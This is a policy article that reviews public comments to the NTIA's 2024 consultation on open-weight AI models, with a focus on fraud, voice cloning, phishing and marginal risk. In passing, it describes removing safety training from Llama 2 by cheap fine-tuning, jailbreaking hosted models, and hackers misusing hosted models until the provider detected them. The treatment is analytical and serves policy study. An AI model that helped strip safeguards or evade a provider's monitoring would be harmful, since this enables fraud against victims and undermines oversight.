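# What public comments to the NTIA said about open AI models and fraud

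## What did the NTIA ask about open models, and who answered?

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Department of Commerce, advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In February 2024 it asked the public about the risks and benefits of AI models that anyone can download. It received more than 300 submissions from companies, campaign groups, researchers and private individuals, and drew on them for a report to President Biden that July. The submissions are public under docket number NTIA-2023-0009.

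Fraud was a side issue in this consultation. Criminals can use AI models to imitate a relative's voice on the phone or write a convincing fake email from a bank, and some commenters discussed whether downloadable models make such crimes easier. But the NTIA had not asked them to, which limits what readers can conclude from their comments.

### Releasing a model's weights

An AI model turns an input, such as a question or a recording, into an output. Its weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine the output. When the NTIA (2024) opened the consultation, it explained that training a large model from scratch is expensive and that a person who has the finished weights can skip it.

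An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, run and modify. Meta's language model Llama 2 and Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion were well-known examples at the time. A hosted model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, stays on its provider's computers. Users reach it only through a website or a programming interface (API), so the provider can monitor what they ask for and block them.

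Once a model's weights are released, users can change the model, mainly by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new language, and it can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse harmful requests. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that came out of the consultation, cites a test in which Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its performance intact. Users can also run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it, and they can pass on copies that the developer can't recall. Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, can take a file down, but people keep the copies they already have. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over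 BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls.

Users can also get around the safeguards on hosted models. They can jailbreak a model by finding prompts that bypass its refusals, or fine-tune it through the API if the provider allows that. A provider can at least screen the data that customers send, but the NTIA thought such countermeasures do not work reliably on open-weight models.

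### Fraud and marginal risk

Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate speech that imitates them. A month before the NTIA published its request, an automated phone call imitated President Biden's voice to mislead voters. That call was also a deepfake, the wider term for synthetic audio, images or video that pass as a recording of a real person or event. In phishing, which is older and doesn't require AI, a criminal sends deceptive messages to get money, passwords or data. In spear-phishing, the criminal tailors the message to one target.

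Much of the argument in the docket is about marginal risk, the risk that open weights add beyond what hosted models and older technology already make possible. To use invented numbers, if criminals could commit 1,000 frauds with hosted models, ordinary telephones and stolen address lists, and 1,050 with open-weight models as well, the marginal risk would be the extra 50. A commenter can think that AI fraud is a serious problem and still estimate that the marginal risk of open weights is close to zero.

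The NTIA later tightened its definition of marginal risk. In its July report, it counted a risk as marginal only if open weights made it greater than the risk from closed models, non-AI technology and smaller AI models. The risk also had to come from future models and go beyond the risk from models already available, a condition that matters most for proposals to restrict releases.

### The president's instruction

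The consultation began with Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and the Federal Register published as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). (President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.) In section 4.6, Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of the NTIA, 270 days, until late July 2024, to consult the public on open-weight models and report back. He wanted input on the risks of people fine-tuning these models or removing their safeguards, the benefits for innovation and research, and voluntary, regulatory and international ways of managing both.

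Section 4.6 contains nothing about fraud, but other parts of the order cover it. Fraud comes first in the opening section's list of societal harms, and in section 2(e) Biden promised "appropriate safeguards" against it. In section 8 he encouraged the independent regulatory agencies to use their powers to protect consumers from fraud, and he encouraged the Federal Communications Commission to act against unwanted robocalls that AI makes worse. Section 4.5 covered synthetic media and led to a separate report on labelling and detection.

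So the White House had assigned fraud to consumer regulators, fakes to another report, and open weights to the NTIA. Voice-cloning scams that use a downloaded model involve all three subjects, and no single part of the order fully covered them.

### The request and its questions

The request for comment appeared in the Federal Register (2024) on 26 February, when nearly four of the nine months had already passed, and comments closed on 27 March. Alan Davidson, who headed the NTIA, spoke of a "tight deadline" in remarks quoted in CDO Magazine's *NTIA Seeks Feedback on Risks and Benefits of Open-Weight AI Models*. The US Chamber of Commerce complained about the short comment period in its submission (Richards, 2024) and had joined other associations in asking for an extension.

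In the background section, the NTIA wrote three paragraphs on the benefits of open models and one on their risks. It gave synthetic non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and mass disinformation as examples of existing problems that unmonitored models might worsen. Both use some of the same techniques as fraud, such as faking faces or writing plausible messages in bulk, but neither involves taking anyone's money.

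The NTIA then asked nine numbered questions, with 39 lettered parts in total. The table gives each question's subject and the part where a comment about fraud would most naturally have gone.

| Question | Subject | Nearest opening for fraud |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What "open" and "widely available" mean | 1(d), on whether some forms of access carry more risk |
| 2 | Risks compared with non-public weights | 2(c), on privacy; 2(d), on security, including threats to the economy |
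| 3 | Benefits compared with closed models | 3(b), on public preparedness for AI risks |
| 4 | Other components, such as data or code | None in particular |
| 5 | Tests, safeguards and other technical issues | 5(b), on protecting people; 5(d), on regaining control of released weights |
| 6 | Legal and business issues | None in particular |
| 7 | Voluntary, domestic and international governance | 7(a), on limiting end use; 7(e), on sites that host models |
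| 8 | Planning for future technology | 8(c), on models outside the legal definition |
| 9 | Anything else | The whole question |

None of the NTIA's questions contGains the words "fraud", "scam", "impersonation" or "phishing". The closest is Question 2(d), in which the NTIA asked whether state or non-state actors could use open weights in novel ways to create or worsen security risks. The NTIA listed "the economy" last among the things under threat. A commenter could fit fraud in there with some effort, but telephone scams are an old crime, and victims tend to think of them as a loss to their household.

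Two follow-up questions under 2(d) concern how these risks compare with those of closed models, and with those of other software and information resources. These questions are about marginal risk, though they don't use the term. Davidson did use it in his remarks, when he asked how the "marginal risks" from foreign adversaries compared with closed models. Commenters therefore had a clear prompt to make the comparison, but not for fraud in particular. An organisation could answer all nine questions conscientiously without mentioning scams, so its silence on the subject is weak evidence that it thought the danger was small.

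### The size threshold

The NTIA's formal subject was narrower than "open models" because Biden had asked about dual-use foundation models. The order defines these as models with broad training data, at least tens of billions of parameters (the weights, whose number measures a model's size) and a wide range of uses. They must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. In its July report, the NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the lower limit.

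Voice-cloning models typically fall below the size threshold. They only turn text or speech into speech that sounds like a given person, which takes far fewer parameters than handling questions on almost any subject, as a language model has to. The NTIA gave no sizes for voice models, but it wrote in a note on AI-generated pornography that the largest version of Stable Diffusion, an image model, had only 3 billion parameters. Voice models also lack the wide range of uses that the definition calls for.

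A general language model can write a phishing email, and some open-weight language models, including the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, were well over the size limit. On a strict reading, then, the NTIA's subject could include phishing but usually not voice cloning.

The NTIA said in its request that it "remains interested" in models outside the scope, and in question 8(c) it asked whether it should look at them. In July it conceded that many capable open-weight models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and that parameter counts may not track performance, especially across different media. The parameter threshold still had a lasting effect through the definition of marginal risk. If a small model can already clone a voice well, a large open-weight model that does it equally well adds no marginal risk under the NTIA's definition, however much harm the cloned voices do.

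Enforcement is also harder against small models, because they can run on a home computer, with no commercial data centre where authorities can start. The NTIA pointed out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in such data centres, which affects how well takedown requests and other legal measures work.

### Who replied

On 5 April 2024 the NTIA (2024) said it had received 332 written comments, and repeated the figure in July. The Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC* reports 362. Neither organisation explains the difference. Late comments might account for some of it, since the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency dated its response May 2024, but that is a guess.

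The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, filed its own letter and signed a joint one drafted by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Other advocates of openness that commented included EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models, and the Wikimedia Foundation. Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, Stability AI and Hugging Face also filed comments, as did the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. So did OpenAI, which offered its leading models only as hosted services.

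Many trade associations responded, including SIIA, which has about 375 member companies in software and information (*Response to NTIA’s Request for Comment*, 2024). Researchers at Stanford and Princeton sent a joint response. Gill (2024), in *CCC Responds to the NTIA’s Request for Information*, reports that Daniel Lopresti of Lehigh University and David Danks of the University of California, San Diego helped write another for the Computing Community Consortium. Among civil-society groups, rights organisations jointly signed the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *Coalition Comments to NTIA on Open-Source AI Systems* (2024). The public-interest group Public Knowledge sent its own response, *Comments of Public Knowledge*, written by three staff members, Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips (2024).

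A smaller set of replies came from organisations that work on security or the dangers of advanced AI, including the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Policy, RAND and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Withers (2024) wrote *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* for the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, and covered the lag between the most advanced models and comparable open-weight ones.

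The Open Source Initiative summarised 31 submissions, 19 from non-profit, academic and trade bodies and 12 from companies. None came from a bank, a telephone company or a firm that verifies identities, all businesses that deal with fraud every day. The NTIA cited dozens of commenters in its chapters on public safety, geopolitics and society, and no such business was among them. Two groups that represent consumers, Public Knowledge and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, did file comments, though neither is chiefly an anti-fraud group.

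Banks and carriers may have filed comments that neither source mentions, or left the matter to an association such as the Chamber of Commerce. If neither group commented, the NTIA did not hear from the people most likely to have data on losses and on the tools criminals use. By contrast, Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual exploitation, told the agency that offenders were already using open-weight models to produce child sexual abuse imagery.

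Neither list is a fair sample of the docket. The Open Source Initiative campaigns for openness and picked responses it found compelling, fewer than one in ten, and it left out OpenAI. The NTIA cited comments that supported points in its own argument. The filings that organisations posted on their own websites are the easiest to consult, but they favour groups with policy staff over individuals. These sources can show what a named commenter wrote about fraud, or that a particular submission does not mention it, but they can't be used to estimate what percentage of the 332 comments did either.

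## Why did many commenters say open weights add little to fraud?

Many commenters wanted the NTIA to judge open-weight models by their marginal risk, but few applied that test to fraud. Hugging Face applied it to voice cloning and Meta to phishing. Others used disinformation as their example and didn't say whether the same reasoning holds for scams. These commenters all argued that criminals can already do much the same harm with hosted models or older technology, so withholding weights would protect few people.

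### Hugging Face on voice cloning

The NTIA asked which risks were the most severe and which the most likely. Hugging Face, whose business depends on developers sharing models, put non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) first because of how new and scalable it is, how badly it hurts people and how much difference openness makes. The company thought the marginal risk of open weights was "less certain" for voice cloning without consent. It wrote that hosted tools can be just as harmful, "with little recourse". It also said that the most worrying models fall well below the proposed size thresholds and that "medium-resourced actors" can easily train them from scratch.

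The point about training from scratch is stronger as an argument against restrictions than as evidence of low marginal risk. An organised gang with a few engineers might manage to train a voice model, but a fraudster working alone probably couldn't, so a free download would be a real help to them. But if medium-sized groups can train these models, one of them can also publish the result, making it available to download whatever the large developers decide.

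### When are open weights worse than an API?

Elsewhere in its comment, Hugging Face set out two lists of conditions. Models of any kind make a threat worse when:

- they create a new way to attack;
- they lower the overall cost of an attack, through generating or distributing content;
- the attackers can't build a tailored model themselves.

Open weights can be riskier than an API when, in addition:

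- the attacker needs to fine-tune the model in ways the API doesn't allow;
- software can easily recognise the malicious content as malicious;
- the safeguards hold up against basic evasion, such as jailbreaking.

Good safeguards on hosted models make open weights riskier by comparison. If a hosted model's safeguards don't stop a criminal, he loses nothing by using it, and an open-weight model gives him little extra.

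A fraudster posing as a supplier might email an accounts department and ask it to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. Fake invoices are an old trick, but a language model makes them easier to write and tailor, and few fraudsters could train such a model themselves. Open weights still add little here, because the email meets none of the conditions on the second list. An ordinary hosted model can write it without fine-tuning. A filter can't easily recognise it as malicious, because honest suppliers send the same message when they change banks. And the fraudster doesn't have to evade any safeguards, since the request looks innocent.

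Hugging Face didn't say whether all the conditions on a list must hold. If they must, the lists are too strict. Phishing is not a new way to attack, so on that reading no model could make it worse, even one that cut its cost to nothing. The second list has a similar problem. If a hosted model reliably refuses a request and an open-weight model fulfils it, the open one is riskier whether or not anyone needs to fine-tune it. If a criminal needs fine-tuning that no API offers, the quality of the API's filters hardly matters.

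The lists also concern what a filter can detect in a single piece of content, whereas a provider can look at the whole account. One fake invoice looks innocent, but a provider has reason to be suspicious when one customer generates 5,000 of them, each in the name of a different supplier. Hugging Face itself named monitoring and rate limits among the benefits of APIs, so its conditions probably understate what a hosted service can do about bulk phishing, though they fit a single, carefully targeted email better.

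A cloned voice is a harder case. Suppose a caller imitates someone's grandson and says he has crashed the car and needs money. Impostors made calls like this before AI, but a convincing voice removes the victim's best reason for doubt. The criminal doesn't need to fine-tune a model if a hosted service will copy a voice from an uploaded recording. The words are also little evidence of fraud, since a scriptwriter might want the same line.

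The call is malicious because the grandson never agreed to it. A provider could check for consent before it copies the voice, for example by asking the speaker to read out a random sentence. Whether software can recognise the abuse therefore depends much more on what the service asks for than on the audio it produces. The safeguard can still fail if a criminal finds just one service with lax checks.

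The contrast with NCII helps explain Hugging Face's ranking. Software can often recognise a sexual image from the image alone, so a well-run hosted service can block it. An abuser with an open-weight image model can avoid that block and can also fine-tune the model to depict a specific person, which a well-run hosted service doesn't offer.

### The Biden robocall

Hugging Face supported its claim about hosted voice tools with one footnote, which cited a January 2024 Bloomberg report. Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs, which sells voice cloning as a hosted service, had banned the account blamed for the fake audio of President Biden. The case shows that whoever made the recording could do it with a hosted tool and didn't need to download a model. But it is a single case, and the aim was to mislead voters rather than to take money.

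It also doesn't quite fit the phrase "little recourse", because ElevenLabs was able to ban the user's account. The ban came too late for the voters who had already answered the phone, and Hugging Face noted elsewhere in its comment that users can easily get around blocks. Still, a developer can't cut off someone who has downloaded a model.

Another problem with using known cases as evidence is that those in which someone identifies the tool will lean towards hosted services, even if criminals use hosted services and locally run models equally. A hosted service can keep records that connect a recording to a customer. If a scammer runs a voice model on his own computer, no provider has such a record, and investigators may have only the audio, if the victim recorded the call.

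Whether hosted tools are equally harmful depends on how carefully the companies check their customers. Open weights add little if most services will copy any voice from any recording, but they become the obvious workaround if most services require consent and enforce it. The robocall isn't enough evidence to tell which is true, because it involved one failure at one company.

The marginal risk of open weights can also change while the models stay the same. In the earlier invented example, there were 1,000 frauds without open-weight models and 1,050 with them. Suppose hosted services then tighten their checks and block 400 of the 1,000. If all the blocked criminals switch to downloaded models, the total stays at 1,050, but the marginal risk of open weights rises from 50 frauds to 450. "Less certain" was a fair description of voice cloning in March 2024, but it depended as much on the hosted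 services of that time as on open weights.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Hugging Face took its approach partly from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), which many advocates of openness cited. The paper is dated 27 February 2024, the day after the NTIA's request appeared. A slightly earlier policy brief by some of the same researchers had already recommended thinking in terms of marginal risk, according to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI at Columbia University.

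Kapoor and colleagues adapted their method from threat modelling in computer security. An analyst works through six steps:

1. Identify the threat: who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how.
2. Describe the harm that already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Give evidence of what open weights add, compared with closed models or older technology.
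5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

They then graded one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse. For spear-phishing they chose a 2023 paper by Hazell, and for voice cloning a 2019 paper by Ovadya and Whittlestone. The table summarises their comments.

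| Step | Hazell on spear-phishing | Ovadya and Whittlestone on voice cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Clear: low-skilled criminals leave the writing of personalised emails to a language model | Clear: financial scams, by people with or without machine-learning skills |
| Existing harm | Examples of successful scams, but no broader estimate of the damage | Some description of financial crime, little on its wider impact |
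| Existing defences | Little on how well email services and operating systems protect users | Some safeguards at voice companies, little on whether they work |
| Marginal risk | No analysis of how open models would get past existing defences | Some discussion of openness, minimal comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Ease of defence | AI-based defences, but not whether anyone needs them | Ways to time or limit a release, but not how much they would help |
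| Assumptions | Not examined | Several stated |

Kapoor and colleagues judged six of the seven studies incomplete, including both of these. They said that the studies might still be sound, but that they didn't demonstrate an increased marginal risk. A study that doesn't compare open and closed models also can't show that the difference is small. The voice-cloning paper was five years old by the time of the consultation, which is a long time in this field.

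The researchers made their own preliminary assessments of only two threats. They thought the marginal risk of open models was low for software that automatically finds security flaws and considerable for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). They made no such assessment for phishing or voice cloning, so on fraud the paper only lists the missing evidence.

They did lean towards low risk for phishing, since email filters can catch a spear-phishing message whether a person or a machine wrote it. An AI provider's filter can't easily recognise the fake-invoice email because the provider sees a request for a polite business letter. An email service can also check who sent the letter, where its links lead and whether the recipient has ever heard from that address. That makes the recipient's email service a better place to stop phishing than the model, although a careful message from a hijacked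 supplier account could still get through.

The six steps also don't specify who must provide the evidence. A lack of studies favours open release if the government may act only on proof of marginal risk, but it would count against release if developers had to prove that a model was safe to release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method isn't enough to determine whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for unforeseen risks.

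### Meta on phishing and Stability AI on fraud

Meta, which releases the Llama models and wanted the government to minimise restrictions on them, gave phishing as its example of a threat that open models make no worse than older technology already does. It conceded that language models could produce sophisticated phishing emails at scale. But it argued that the harm occurs only when someone receives the email and acts on it, and that "malicious actors do not need LLMs to generate phishing content". Citing work by Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, Meta said language models are good at detecting such emails. It added that measures such as multifactor authentication work no matter how the attacker wrote the message.

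The number and quality of phishing emails matter, even though phishing only works if someone responds. If one recipient in a thousand falls for a scam, 10,000 emails produce ten victims and 100,000 produce a hundred. Better writing could also raise the rate.

Meta's point about authentication is stronger, though it covers only part of the problem. A second login step can stop a thief who has stolen a password, but it doesn't protect an accountant who logs in properly and pays a fake invoice. Since Meta was comparing language models with older technology, its authentication example also doesn't show whether open models are worse than hosted ones. The fake-invoice example is better evidence on that question, and it mostly supports Meta.

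Meta was more cautious with its own audio model, Audiobox, than its argument for open weights would suggest. It published only a demonstration and a research paper, and gave a small group of researchers access to the model itself. It told the NTIA that tools like this "can raise concerns about voice impersonation or other abuses". If open weights made no difference to voice cloning, that concern would have given Meta little reason to withhold them. Companies are cautious for many reasons, so the decision doesn't prove that the marginal risk was high, but it does suggest that Meta, an advocate of open release, saw some added risk.

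Stability AI, which also develops open models commercially, took fraud more seriously than most commenters. In *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), it listed fraud among the "most immediate and tangible risks" of generative AI and accepted that open models pose particular difficulties for preventing misuse. But it argued that requiring approval before release would be inconsistent, because the government doesn't require it for products such as Photoshop, Word and WhatsApp, which have also contributed to deepfakes, fake news and phishing scams.

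That argument is about how to regulate, and it could be right even if open weights added a good deal to fraud. Stability AI's statement that there was little evidence of a material increase in marginal risk was about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, not fraud.

### Who endorsed the test?

The broadest endorsement came in the joint letter from Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024). Twenty-three organisations and 24 academics signed it, including EleutherAI, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the security expert Bruce Schneier. They asked for policy based on "clear evidence of marginal risks" and acknowledged that openness may worsen some risks. They didn't mention fraud, though they sent copies to the heads of two consumer protection agencies, the Federal Trade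 Commission and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

Two of the signatories developed the point in their own comments. In *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute*, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argued that people often blame open models for disinformation that closed models can produce too. They named child sexual abuse material as an area where open models were already doing measurable harm. Their discussion of cybersecurity "and related harms to people" doesn't cover scams. Public Knowledge's comment doesn't mention fraud, phishing or impersonation either. Mozilla welcomed the focus on marginal risk in the agency's July report in a blog post, *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI*, but didn't mention fraud.

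| Submission | What it contains on fraud | Main example of marginal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Voice cloning: marginal risk "less certain" | NCII, as the most pressing risk |
| Meta | Phishing: no added risk over older technology | Phishing |
| Stability AI | Fraud an immediate risk of generative AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats |
| Joint letter | Nothing | Disinformation |
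| Garcia and colleagues | Nothing | Disinformation |
| Trivedi and Meysenburg | Nothing in its discussion of harms to people | Disinformation; child sexual abuse material |

All six submissions cite Kapoor and colleagues, so they are not six independent judgments. The paper's 25 authors included employees of Hugging Face, Meta, GitHub, CDT and EleutherAI, and the head of the Open Source Initiative. Kevin Bankston of CDT, a co-author, was also a contact for the joint letter, and eight of the academics who signed the letter were co-authors too. These ties don't make the method wrong, and Hugging Face and Meta cited the paper openly. But the number of endorsements is better evidence of how well the method had spread among supporters of openness than of how open weights affect fraud.

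The term "marginal risk" can also be misleading. In Public Knowledge's comment, Garcia and colleagues first used it for the added risk, whatever its size, then wrote a page later that open models "generally present only marginal risks compared to closed systems". In the second passage, "marginal" means "minor", but the comparison was supposed to determine whether the added risk is minor.

The disinformation example also doesn't fully apply to fraud. The joint letter cited research by Kapoor and Narayanan, who argued that disinformation isn't limited by the cost of making it. A propagandist also has to reach a large audience and keep fake accounts running, so cheaper content may not help much. But a fraudster can profit from one victim. If he already has the victim's phone number and a recording of her grandson, a convincing imitation of the grandson's voice may be the only thing he lacks.

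## Why did other commenters say open weights make misuse harder to stop?

A company that hosts a voice-cloning model can close a scammer's account, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the model. Several commenters saw this loss of control as a reason to be careful with open weights. They argued that developers can't undo a release or see how people use the model, that users can remove the safeguards, and that a free download helps people who could never have built the model themselves.

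### Undoing a release

In his comment for the Center for a New American Security, Withers called the release of weights "effectively irreversible", because developers can't recall them if someone later discovers a dangerous capability. The Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, also listed irreversibility among the features that could make open models riskier than closed ones.

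Suppose a company discovers, a month after launching a voice model, that the model can copy a voice from a five-second voicemail greeting. If the company hosts the model, it can start requiring proof of consent from every customer the same day. If it has released the weights, it can publish a more restricted version, but a gang that already has the old one has no reason to switch.

Withers expected any one model to have less impact as developers released better ones. That is less reassuring about fraud than about military uses, because armed forces want to keep up with their rivals, while phone scammers who target pensioners only need a voice that sounds convincing over a poor line. A model that can produce such a voice today will probably still be good enough in five years.

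It matters less that a release is irreversible if a similar model is already on the internet, or soon will be. The NTIA quoted an estimate by the Center for AI Policy that open-weight models were about a year and a half behind closed ones. If so, a developer who keeps a leading model's weights private delays fraudsters by about that long. Withers thought the gap might widen, partly because training was getting more expensive and the leading companies were revealing less about their methods. Banks could use the delay to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. The delay would help less against phishing, since, as Meta conceded, language models could already write sophisticated phishing emails.

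### Monitoring and safeguards

Withers also pointed to the control hosted providers keep over their users. The Transformative Futures Institute made the same case in a passage the NTIA quoted, saying that a developer can serve a wide range of users through an API and still block dangerous content and keep testing the model. The Future of Life Institute added that "open" systems lie on a spectrum of access. For example, a developer who gives weights only to vetted researchers at least knows who has them.

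As with bulk fake invoices, a provider can use its records to detect a voice scam that no single victim could recognise. If one customer has copied 60 people's voices in a week and used each one to say "I've crashed the car", the voice service could close the account, look for other accounts that use the same payment card and pass the details to the police.

Investigators can sometimes detect the misuse of a downloaded model without such records. The NTIA, citing a press report on findings by the security company CrowdStrike, said Llama 2 "may have helped" attackers steal employees' login details. Telephone companies also see the calls, and banks see the payments, whatever model a fraudster uses. Open weights therefore remove one of several places to catch a fraudster. How much this matters depends on how often AI providers catch scams that banks and telephone companies miss.

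Another commenter, Anthony Barrett, told the NTIA that users can remove developers' safeguards "relatively easily" from open-weight models. Withers explained that this is possible because training a model to refuse harmful requests has largely failed to remove the underlying abilities, so a little more training can bring them back.

Removing a model's safeguards helps a fraudster only if they would have stopped him, and they usually don't stop him from writing a fake invoice. But a modified open-weight model would pose as a tax inspector and threaten someone with arrest, or keep up a false romance for weeks before asking for money, both of which a hosted model might refuse to do.

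A voice-cloning company may run its consent check on its website, not in the model's weights. A person who downloads the model then avoids the check without having to remove anything from it.

### The pool of offenders

Withers argued that released weights give a "significant head start" to people who can't or won't pay to train a model from scratch. The NTIA thought open models could enable social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information), including through voice cloning and automated phishing. It also warned that misuse on a larger scale could overwhelm law enforcement.

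An amateur may still find a hosted service easier, because a downloaded model requires installing software and perhaps buying a better computer. Withers himself wrote that running the largest models on consumer hardware is impracticable and that the leading companies were competing on price. Small voice models are easier to run, but open weights probably help organised gangs first, since gangs can pay someone with the technical skills.

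Amateurs can misuse an open model more easily once somebody builds a simple app around it. The NTIA gave the example of "nudifying" apps based on open models, which had made intimate-image abuse cheap and easy. A voice-cloning app could do the same for telephone scams. But the NTIA also noted that attackers with few resources had been getting better tools for years, so AI might only continue that trend.

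### OpenAI's example and the NTIA's reply

OpenAI (2024) described how it had worked with Microsoft to detect, study and disrupt several state-linked groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI said this would have been impossible if it had released the models' weights, because the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without ever dealing with the company.

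These were state-linked hackers, and OpenAI didn't extend the example to fraudsters. Its comment doesn't mention scams or impersonation, and it gives no figures for accounts banned for fraud. It mentions phishing only once, as a worry OpenAI had in 2019 about its early language model GPT-2. The company released that model in stages, starting with a small version, and published the full weights after it "did not observe significant misuse effects". But OpenAI could have missed some misuse, because a phishing email doesn't reveal which model wrote it, and criminals could download the smaller versions and use them without OpenAI knowing.

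The NTIA replied that the groups had been using closed models, which suggested that adversaries might use them even when open ones were available. This is a fair point about marginal risk, but it doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim about what a company can do once it finds a hostile user. OpenAI could only catch groups that used its own service, so the example can't show how many others were using open-weight models.

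The hackers' choice is also a poor guide to what fraudsters will choose. If the best models are closed, someone who needs advanced help with code has a reason to use a closed one and risk discovery, but a fraudster who needs a plausible email can avoid that risk by using a weaker open model.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in hosted access and acknowledged that it chose an API in 2020 partly to pay for its research. But it wanted both open-weight and hosted releases, and said that the difference in safeguards had "limited consequences" so far because even its most capable models weren't especially risky.

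That judgement was about catastrophic risks. OpenAI tested whether its models could help with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, act autonomously, or persuade individuals. Persuading individuals is close to what a con artist does, but it isn't clear that thousands of separate thefts of a few thousand dollars each would count as a catastrophe under such a test.

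### Elections, China and civil rights

The Partnership on AI didn't mention scams either. Its example was synthetic media in elections, where it saw limits to measures that depend on responsible behaviour by "good actors". It still thought these measures worthwhile because they create friction that slows the spread of harmful material. Slowing the spread does little against telephone fraud, since a scam call only has to reach one person.

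Withers's argument was about national security. In the excerpts his think tank published, he warned that states with their own data on hacking techniques could use it to train a downloaded model for cyber operations, and that Chinese laboratories could download models that US chip controls might prevent them from training themselves. He didn't mention scams or impersonation in those excerpts.

Access Now, a digital-rights group, came closer to discussing fraud. In a passage that the NTIA quoted, the group warned that "nefarious actors" could remove safety features and produce disinformation, harmful imagery and deceptive language "at scale". Deceptive language could include phishing, but the NTIA used the passage to support a point about disinformation.

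The NTIA also cited the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) on political deepfakes and on the danger that AI developers will train future models on disinformation. But according to the Open Source Initiative, EPIC also told the NTIA that open weights may lead to more independent evaluation and more competition.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2024) filed a joint comment with the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the Center for American Progress and the National Fair Housing Alliance. These civil-rights groups worried about automated decisions on housing, jobs, credit and public benefits. They mostly favoured openness because it helps outsiders check such systems for discrimination, but they opposed a blanket exemption from regulation for open models. They didn't argue that releases are irreversible or that private use is hard to monitor, and they didn't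 mention scams or impersonation.

In one of their examples, tenant-screening software attaches an eviction record to the wrong person because two people have similar names. The landlord has an address and a legal duty not to discriminate, so a regulator can demand an audit. Deliberate fraud is a different problem, because a gang that uses someone else's name on purpose will not submit to an audit. Openness makes it easier to hold the landlord to account, but it gives no comparable help to the gang's victims.

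### Who has to prove what?

Many of these commenters agreed with the majority that marginal risk was the right measure. Researchers at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI and at Princeton urged the NTIA to use it in a response published by the institute (Stanford HAI, 2024). The Partnership on AI also told policymakers to focus on marginal risk and had endorsed the joint letter by Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The NTIA found that commenters generally accepted the approach. It quoted the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which worries about biological weapons, as a supporter.

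Commenters disagreed about what to do while evidence was limited. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, told the NTIA that the evidence on marginal risk didn't justify government restrictions. The Partnership on AI also wanted government restrictions only where someone had shown they were necessary. But it advised developers of the most advanced models to restrict access at first and consider open release later, if they could demonstrate adequate safeguards.

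The best argument for putting the burden on developers is that releasing a model's weights can't be undone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company expects releasing the weights of a new voice model to bring $20 million a year in benefits, but sees a 10% chance that it will also add $100 million a year in fraud. The expected net benefit is $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years, which seems to favor release.

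Suppose the company first hosts the model for a year and learns whether the danger is real. For simplicity, assume the hosted year brings no benefits and no fraud. The company then releases the weights only if they are harmless, so there is a 90% chance of $20 million a year in benefits for four years. That is worth $72 million on average, which makes waiting better than immediate release, though immediate release also looked worthwhile.

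The advantage of waiting depends on two assumptions. If the company learns nothing from the hosted year and releases the model anyway, waiting is worth only $40 million. If fraudsters can already download an equally good model, the release adds no fraud, so the company loses a year of benefits without preventing any. Both assumptions may be false for voice cloning. The company won't learn what fraudsters would do with the weights if they avoid its monitored service, and Hugging Face told the NTIA that medium-sized groups could easily train the most worrying models themselves.

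The NTIA recognised that most research covers models that developers have already released, so evidence that would justify restricting a model might arrive only after its release. It also wrote that distributing an unsafe system isn't wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

Even the cautious commenters, though, asked for little that would apply to voice cloning. The Partnership on AI wanted some safeguards for every foundation model, but its advice on delaying open release covered only cutting-edge, general-purpose ones. OpenAI wanted developers to assess catastrophic risks for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create, but thought cheaper models should be exempt. A small model that only copies voices would fall outside both the advice on delay and the risk assessments.

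### What would test the monitoring argument?

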